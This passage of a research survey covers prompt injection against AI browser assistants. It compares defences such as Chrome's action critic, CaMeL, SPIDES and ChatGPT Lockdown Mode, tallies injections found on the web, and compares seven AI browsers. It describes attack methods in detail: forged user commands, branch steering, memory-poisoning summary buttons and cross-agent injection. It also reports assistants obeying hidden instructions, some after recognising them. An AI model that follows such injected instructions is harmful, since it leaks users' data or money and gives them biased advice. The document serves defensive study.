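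A planning model reads pages and proposes each action. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then judges whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered page content, so text on a hostile page cannot reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the planning model gets feedback and tries again, and it can return control to the user after repeated failures. An attacker who steers the planning model may still have some indirect influence over what the critic reads, because that model produces the proposal.

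Chrome also limits which origins the assistant can use for a task. In the full design, the assistant can read from "read-only" origins, and can also click and type on "read-writable" ones. If a page contains an advertisement in a frame from any other origin, Chrome doesn't show that frame to the model. The functions that choose the permitted origins don't receive untrusted web content.

For the article-to-email request, Chrome could make the news site read-only and Gmail read-writable to allow the task. But a hostile comment under the article could still contain instructions to change the email's recipient. The origin sets wouldn't block that change because Gmail is a permitted destination, so the critic or the user would have to catch it.

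Most of the layers combine a fixed rule with a model's judgement:

| Layer | Fixed rule | Model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | It receives no unfiltered page content | Whether an action serves the user's goal |
| Origin sets | The assistant can use only permitted origins | Which origins are relevant to the task |
| Web addresses written by the model | They must be known, public addresses | None described |
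| Confirmations | Chrome asks before opening a site on its sensitive list | Whether another action is serious enough to ask about |
| Injection detector | Chrome blocks actions based on flagged content | Whether a page contains an injection |

The origin limit therefore depends on a model's judgment, even though software enforces it. If the model wrongly decides that a site is relevant, the limit doesn't protect that site. The address check is more dependable because an attacker who wants the assistant to put stolen data in a web address needs a new address for each theft, and that address won't be on a list of known public ones.

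The first version tracked only the read-writable set. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) again describes the critic, the origin limits and the confirmations but does not mention a separate read-only set, so it is unclear whether Google has added one. Chrome's history now marks pages that the agent opened in the background. Companies that pay for Chrome Enterprise Premium can apply their data rules to agents, so an agent cannot export data that the employee is not allowed to export.

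Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives an attack success rate for these layers. Zenity's successful attack on Gemini in Chrome that same month suggests they do not stop every attack, although it is unclear which layers were active in that test.

### A measured action checker

Lee and colleagues built a checker similar to Chrome's critic and published measurements. They used two assistants, BrowserOS and Nanobrowser, which each have a planner that sets the next subtask and a navigator that chooses clicks and page visits. Nanobrowser already kept web pages from its planner, and the researchers changed BrowserOS to do the same. They then added the checker, another model that reviews each action the navigator proposes and the navigator's stated reason for it. The checker compares the action with the user's request, the plan and earlier actions, then allows or blocks it.

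They tested both assistants on 100 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of errands on working websites:

| Assistant | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserOS | 89% | 0% | 20% | 14% |
| Nanobrowser | 52% | 0% | 27% | 29% |

Most of the improvement in BrowserOS came from hiding pages from the planner. After that change, only 15 of the 100 injections led the navigator to propose the attacker's action, and the checker blocked all 15. But hiding pages is not reliable by itself, since 52% of injections worked on Nanobrowser, whose planner never read them.

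The injections were fairly weak. Each was meant to trigger only one action, opening a web address. The researchers made them imitate the text markers that BrowserOS puts around page content but did not adapt them to the checker.

An attacker who knew about the checker might succeed more often. A hostile page can influence the navigator's stated reason, which the checker reads. The checker also treats earlier actions as trusted because it has already approved them, so one mistaken approval could make the next harmful action seem consistent with the task.

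The effect on ordinary tasks is also uncertain. With the defence, BrowserOS completed six fewer tasks out of 100, which could be chance. Both assistants failed most tasks even without the defence, so the test is a poor guide to how much a checker would slow down a more capable assistant.

### Planning before reading any page

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, makes the assistant commit to a plan before any model reads untrusted text. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed it in 2025, building on a design by Willison that uses two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. For the article-to-email request, the steps would be:

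1. A privileged model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the article. It writes a short program that gets the article, has it summarised and emails the summary to the person the user named.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To summarise the article, the interpreter calls a quarantined model, which has no tools. It stores the summary as a variable that the privileged model never reads.
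4. The interpreter attaches capabilities to every value. These are tags that record where the value came from and who may read it, and the summary inherits them from the article.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the call, its inputs and their capabilities, and either allows or refuses it.

A hostile comment under the article could still make the summary false, but it could not make the assistant send a second email because the program has no step for that.

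Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this guarantee control-flow integrity. Let *u* be the user's request, *e* the descriptions of the tools and *d* the content of the pages. The privileged model produces

plan = *P*(*u*, *e*).

Since *d* does not appear in the formula, no wording on a page can change the plan. The plan may contain branches, such as one action if a meeting is on Monday and another if it isn't. Page content can affect which branch runs, but it cannot add a new one.

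The policies deal with attacks that change a value without changing the plan. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a plan that looks up Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message. Someone in the channel could supply a false address, and the plan would still run as written. A policy could block the message because the address came from an untrusted source.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves, for a formal model of such agents, that changing data the system labels as untrusted cannot change any value it still counts as trusted. In a real product, this result would depend on correct labels.

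*P* stays the same for every page, so CaMeL should resist wording that defeats a trained model. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested this with a simplified version of CaMeL that kept only the split between planner and reader. Injections that reframed data theft to disguise it succeeded 32.5% of the time against a model trained with SecAlign and never against the split design.

### Two extensions of CaMeL

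CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a long task may run for some time before a policy blocks its last step. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before it starts. It converts the program into a map of possible steps and searches every path for a violation, such as a payment to an account named in untrusted text. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of the failing path and tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to check them, so it may reject some safe plans.

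Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more serious gap. CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent gives work to another, even if both use CaMeL. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent obtained a summary of a database of job applicants and included it in a request to an agent that sends notifications. The second agent treated the entire request as the user's words, so an instruction hidden in the database became part of its plan, and it emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

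A repair called multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps everything from tool results out of the instruction channel. On a benchmark with five models, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. However, the benchmark used fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted them all even without CaMeL. A better reason to trust multi-CaMeL is that it closes the channel used by every attack that succeeded when agents used CaMeL separately.

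### Labels inside a web page

CaMeL's policies are easier to write for a tool that only sends email than for a browser click, which may follow a link or delete an account. Web pages are also hard to label, because one page can contain a shop's own text, strangers' reviews and the customer's card details.

SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues published in October 2026, relies on website operators to label the parts of their pages. Each label records whether the operator vouches for the content and which origins may receive it. The user keeps a list of operators they trust, and SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted.

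SPIDES initially hides untrusted or private content from the assistant behind placeholders. The assistant can use a model without tools to process the hidden content, or it can request direct access to it. If the assistant reads untrusted content, SPIDES treats the whole conversation as untrusted from then on.

Two conditions determine which actions need approval:

- **Trusted action:** neither the conversation nor the action's inputs contain untrusted content.
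- **Permitted flow:** the destination is allowed to receive all the data involved.

Clicking a button or submitting a form on a trusted site must meet the trusted-action condition, because the user may be signed in there. Actions that can only send data, such as filling in a text box, need to meet only one of the two conditions. If an action does not meet these requirements, SPIDES asks the user.

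The researchers tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They made the severe assumption that the attacker could choose a model's output whenever the model had read hostile content. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, which does not check for leaks within one site. SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model.

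The result of zero follows from the design, as long as the labels are correct and the user refuses every harmful request. The researchers assumed a user who always does. SPIDES requested approval 1.84 times per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, so real users of SPIDES would have more chances to approve something harmful.

Getting sites to label their content may be an even greater obstacle. SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trusted and public. If a user trusts a shop that has not labelled its reviews, a hostile review gets the same status as the shop's own text.

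### The cost in completed tasks

These designs are most restrictive when the next step depends on what a page says. An assistant can't plan how to follow a printer's setup guide without reading it, but reading it first exposes the assistant to any hostile instructions in the guide.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that several agents shared. It reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced the share by another 3.2 points on average. The researchers set no data policies, so a product that enforced such policies might complete even fewer tasks.

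Assistants that work from screenshots needed longer plans. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write the entire plan before seeing the screen, with alternatives for what might appear there. The average plan had 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for CaMeL's plans on a simpler benchmark with tools for tasks such as sending email.

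Without this isolation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the automatically scored tasks. With it, the assistant completed 31 of those 109 (28%) on one attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts. Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which one worked, and repeating a task like buying a ticket five times would be risky. The isolated assistant used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the unprotected one.

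The long plans also give an attacker more branches to choose from. Many plans include a step for closing cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and it led the assistant to an attacker's website. They call this branch steering. They tried checking the page's code and asking a second model, but neither reliably prevented it. The attacker still could not add actions to the plan, so branch steering gives much less control than an ordinary injection.

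Tracking data has its own drawback, which *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls label creep. If software labels everything that untrusted text may have influenced as untrusted, the label can spread until the agent is unusable. In SPIDES, for instance, once the assistant has read one untrusted review, every later click on a trusted site in that conversation needs approval.

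The evidence suggests that the right limit depends on the task. Planning in advance suits a routine task such as filing invoices, where the steps rarely change. A shopping assistant has to react to the pages it finds, so Chrome's looser combination is probably more practical, although it offers a weaker guarantee.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

An assistant can also be useful even if its contact with the outside world is limited. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting for people at high risk of attack, such as executives and security staff. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

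ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is meant to keep private data from leaking even if hostile text steers the model. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. If the model follows an injected instruction to open an address containing stolen data, the attacker's server should receive nothing.

According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting has these effects:

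| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored pages only, which may be out of date |
| Images in replies | ChatGPT may not display them or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Network access for code written in Canvas | Off |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off |
| Uploaded files, memory and shared conversations | No change |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | No change |

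The image limit would probably have prevented the small leak in Permiso's test, where loading a picture revealed the user's IP address. The false security alert might still have appeared, because Lockdown Mode does not stop injected text from affecting a reply.

Connected apps are the main remaining risk. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes to them when either conflicts with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, it does not automatically turn off every app, so the administrator has to choose which ones to leave on. OpenAI advises against letting an app write anything that an attacker might be able to see, and says Lockdown Mode does not guarantee that data cannot leak.

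A user in Lockdown Mode could ask for a summary of a news article if OpenAI had a stored copy, but would usually have to send any emails themselves. This is a small inconvenience for one email, but it removes most of the benefit for someone who bought an assistant to handle their correspondence.

### When the command is forged

Several of these designs decide whether to allow an action by checking whether it serves the user's request. If an attacker forges a different request, the software checks the action against the forged one. The attacker's action serves that request, so even a perfect check allows it.

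The designs differ in how much they rely on the command:

| Design | What it assumes about the command | Effect of a forged command |
|---|---|---|
| Origin rule | Nothing | The same limits on requests apply |
| Chrome's critic | It states the user's goal | The attacker's action matches the goal |
| Action checker | It is genuine, as are the plan and earlier actions | All three support the attacker's action |
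| CaMeL | It is a safe basis for the plan | The attacker chooses the plan, but data policies still apply |
| SPIDES | It is trusted | The attacker's action can meet the trusted-action condition |
| Lockdown Mode | Nothing | The same features remain off |

Lee and colleagues' checker treats the user's prompt as trusted, but their main attack forges that prompt. The checker therefore depends on the sender check that they also recommend.

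A forged command also removes much of SPIDES' protection for private data. An action that just sends data needs to meet only one of the two conditions, and a forged command can meet the trusted-action condition because SPIDES labels the prompt as trusted. The software would then let the action send private data to any site. Zverev and colleagues exclude attacks on the browser itself from the scope of their design and assume that other defences stop them.

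CaMeL can retain some protection if its policies don't depend on the request. If a document's capabilities allow only colleagues to read it, a policy can block any email that would send it to an outsider, whoever gave the command. That policy would not stop a forged request to send the document to the wrong colleague.

The origin rule also gives only partial protection. If a forged command opens a new chat, the list of origins is empty and the assistant can go to Gmail. It then can't send the user's messages to the attacker's server, which has a different origin, but it can email them to the attacker from within Gmail, because that requires only one origin.

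Asking the user to confirm an action can catch what these checks miss, because it does not rely on the earlier command. If an attacker forges a request to forward the user's mail, a confirmation prompt that the attacker cannot answer would show the user an email they never asked to send.

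## Attacks found in use and comparisons of products

Most published attacks on in-page assistants are demonstrations, in which researchers use their own accounts and invented data. A demonstration can prove that an attack works on one version of a product, but not that criminals use it or that it works often.

Injected text on a public web page is evidence that someone tried to influence AI systems, perhaps only as a joke. It doesn't show that an assistant read or obeyed it. To confirm harm, an investigator would need records of a real user's assistant following the attacker's instructions, and of what the user lost as a result.

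### Injected text on public web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, made the most detailed count so far of prompt injections on web pages. They used software to search about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. Two reviewers then sorted the 27,860 matches, grouping similar ones and opening examples in a browser. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

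That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The researchers found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, which scan internet servers. They had searched those services specifically for injection phrases, so only the Common Crawl figures indicate how common injections are.

Website operators had written 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 18% came from people who supplied content such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% came from comments and similar posts. The table shows what the authors of all 15,387 injections seemed to want. Some had more than one aim:

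| Apparent aim | Injections | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Produce random numbers or endless nonsense |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | Don't train on this page |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a certain word in a form |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Do some other task |
| Promote a business, source or person | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
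| Steal information | 13 | Reveal hidden instructions or secrets |

Most of the injections found in use are part of a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their pages automatically. Data theft, the usual aim in researchers' demonstrations, was the rarest aim. About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page, so an assistant that reads only the displayed page would probably never receive them.

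The injections look crude partly because of how Khodayari and colleagues searched for them. They searched for phrases that directly tell a model to drop its current task, and 99% of the injections they found did this. They would have missed attackers who used subtler wording, wrote in another language, put the text in an image or showed it only to AI visitors. They therefore describe their count as a lower bound.

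Many of the injections were also old. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% had already contained one.

To test whether such text works, the researchers chose 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, making 5,200 runs in total. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% when the model received plain text, 1.1% when it received the page's HTML code and 0.2% when it received the server's full response. Converting a page to plain text removes the code that would show that a passage is hidden.

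The rates for the longer formats are low partly because some runs failed. Some pages were too long for the models, and about a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the full-response runs ended in errors. Small models were the most vulnerable, following the injected instructions in 8% of plain-text runs, while closed models such as GPT followed them in 5 of 800 runs across all formats. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

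This experiment tested models summarising pages, not complete assistants with tools, so it doesn't show whether any released assistant obeyed these pages or what it would have done next.

A rough calculation suggests that users are rarely harmed by injections they encounter by chance. If an assistant read random pages from the archive and followed injections as often as the closed models did, it would follow one about every 20 million pages, and the most likely result would be nonsense output. Real browsing isn't random, and popular sites had fewer injections than obscure ones. The estimate also doesn't cover targeted attacks, such as an injection emailed to a chosen victim.

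### What Google and Unit 42 found

Google searched several editions of the same archive and published its findings in April 2026. It also began by searching for known phrases, then used Gemini to classify the matches and had people check the results. It found pranks, self-promotion, attempts to keep AI systems away and helpful advice on how to summarise a page. One site was designed to lure AI visitors to a page that never finished loading.

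Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, but it did not publish the number of pages, so the rise could represent very few. According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, some pages contained instructions for an AI to collect credentials and email them. Google judged one data-theft example to be a website author's experiment, and it saw little use of the more advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

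Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) uses the company's own monitoring data to describe an advertising scam and 12 other cases. In the scam, a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount contained hidden text telling an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 found 24 injection attempts on a single page. Injections on other pages were meant to make an assistant buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 to a payment account.

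Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively" using indirect prompt injection. Its cases are good evidence that people with criminal aims are trying to, but it knew of no confirmed case in which an injection had fooled an advertisement checker in real use. Unit 42 had little information about which techniques succeeded, so it rated each case by the attacker's intent. For example, it rated a hidden line telling an AI to delete its database as "critical". Google found similar destructive commands and thought most were experiments or pranks that were unlikely to work.

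The most common aim in Unit 42's data was irrelevant output, at 28.6%, which fits the larger survey. But Unit 42 classed 37.8% of its injections as visible text, while Khodayari and colleagues confirmed that fewer than 2% of theirs were visible. Unit 42 doesn't state how many pages it examined, so its percentages can't show how common each type is on the web.

Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten cases, including attempted fraud and theft of access keys. Forcepoint and Unit 42's parent company both sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in drawing attention to these threats.

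### Promotional instructions behind a summary button

A search for text that tells a model to drop its task would probably miss many forged user commands, because these have no task to override. Microsoft (2026) found commercial examples of such commands by examining links to AI assistants in email traffic. Over 60 days, it identified 50 different prompts that 31 companies had used to try to put promotional text in an assistant's memory. The companies were in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law.

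Many of the prompts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt that asked for the summary, then told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included full marketing copy. Anyone can add such a button with free code or a website plugin. The makers of these tools advertise them as a way to get a site cited more often in AI replies.

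All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Their prompts manipulated the user's command for commercial purposes but did not try to take the user's data or money. The user clicked to get a summary, and the company added its own request in the user's name. The assistant could then treat the company's advertising as the user's preference.

Biased advice could still do harm, especially if it concerns health or money. Microsoft also warns that an assistant told to trust a site may trust comments that strangers post there.

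Users may not notice the attack because they get the summary they asked for, and a biased recommendation might come weeks later. Few would think to check the assistant's saved memories after clicking a summary button.

Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the text or whether any recommendation changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and some behaviour reported earlier did not recur when tested again.

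### A comparison of seven AI browsers

The damage from an injection depends on what the assistant can do, and products differ greatly. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, compared seven of them at the University of Washington in late January and early February 2026. They built test pages on two domains and gave each assistant the same tasks by hand, such as describing an embedded frame or filling in a text box. They tested Atlas both with and without its agent mode:

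| Product | Read frames from other sites | Read tabs from other sites | Typed when the user asked | Typed when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
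| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Leo in Brave | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The assistants that read frames from other sites could also type on pages without switching modes. Together, these abilities let an attacker obtain data from one site and send it to another, so the protection the same-origin policy gives the user depends on how well the model resists prompt injection.

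The researchers completed the attack only on Atlas in agent mode, where a page and a frame embedded in it each stole text from the other. Theft by the frame is the more realistic danger, because many advertisements are frames from other sites, while sites with private data usually restrict which sites can embed them.

Claude, Gemini and Comet did not follow the page's instructions, but the researchers used a simple injection and did not try to improve it. They also told each assistant to do what the page instructed, which gave the page more authority than a request for a summary would. The last column is therefore weak evidence of how each product would handle a real attack.

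Assistants that could do more were generally riskier, though the kind of power mattered. Copilot could read every open tab without asking, but it couldn't type on a page, so an injection had fewer ways to send data out. Claude was the only assistant that could run its own scripts on any page, including inside frames. Claude and Atlas in agent mode could also read passwords that the page displayed as dots.

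Firefox's assistant received only the text of the main page, in a fixed prompt that the user could see. According to the University of Washington, it was the least risky product tested and also the most limited. It would be little help with booking a trip, for example.

A single update can change these results. Gemini couldn't type on pages in the researchers' early experiments, but it could after Google released auto browse in late January. When an assistant didn't do something, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the software prevented it or the model refused, and different wording might overcome a refusal.

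Near the end of the tests, Comet combined facts it remembered from pages on different sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest that a fake bank page could use this to put a false phone number into an assistant's memory, and the assistant might later give that number to the user. The page wouldn't need to contain any instructions.

The researchers gave the companies more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft responded constructively. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Perplexity and the makers of Firefox had not replied when the paper came out, though the university later reported that Perplexity had also declined. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the work, but Edge did well mostly because Copilot lacked certain abilities.

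Roesner and Kohlbrenner advised particular caution with Claude in Chrome because it can run scripts. They also recommended that people avoid agentic browsers for now. The table is partly out of date because OpenAI has withdrawn Atlas and Anthropic has changed how Claude asks for approval.

### Why harm is hard to count

The web surveys did not cover the places where many of the most serious demonstrations began. Common Crawl contains no private email, calendar invitations or company documents, and it leaves out most social media. If an attacker emails an injection to someone, usually only that person, their employer and the companies that handle the mail can find it.

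A successful attack may look like ordinary use. Websites record the assistant's actions under the user's name, and the chat history may show a forged command as something the user typed. An attacker may also delete the evidence, as LayerX did in its demonstrations. Users who find a strange message in their sent mail might suspect a stolen password, and those who get biased shopping advice might not notice anything wrong.

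A vendor's statement that it knows of no exploitation is only as reliable as its records. Microsoft knew of no customer harmed through EchoLeak, which it patched in May 2025. But until that August, Copilot could read a file without leaving an entry in the customer's audit log, so customers could not have relied on that log to check, though Microsoft may have had other records.

Published demonstrations have the opposite bias. They can make assistants seem easier to attack than they are, because researchers mostly publish attacks that worked, and a vendor may, as OpenAI did, reject a report that lacks a complete attack. Some reports, including the one by Trail of Bits, leave out product names, so users can't tell whether their own browser is affected.

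Harm may also be uncommon because criminals have easier methods. Google points out that prompt injection used to be difficult, and that AI systems often failed to carry out harmful actions reliably even after an attacker had taken control. Ordinary phishing may have paid better. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as assistants become more capable and attackers automate their work.

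Several vendors already run detectors on the text their assistants read. They could provide much better evidence by publishing how often the detectors find injections in real use and how often the assistant then does something the user did not request. Those figures would still miss most forged commands, because the software records them as the user's own requests.
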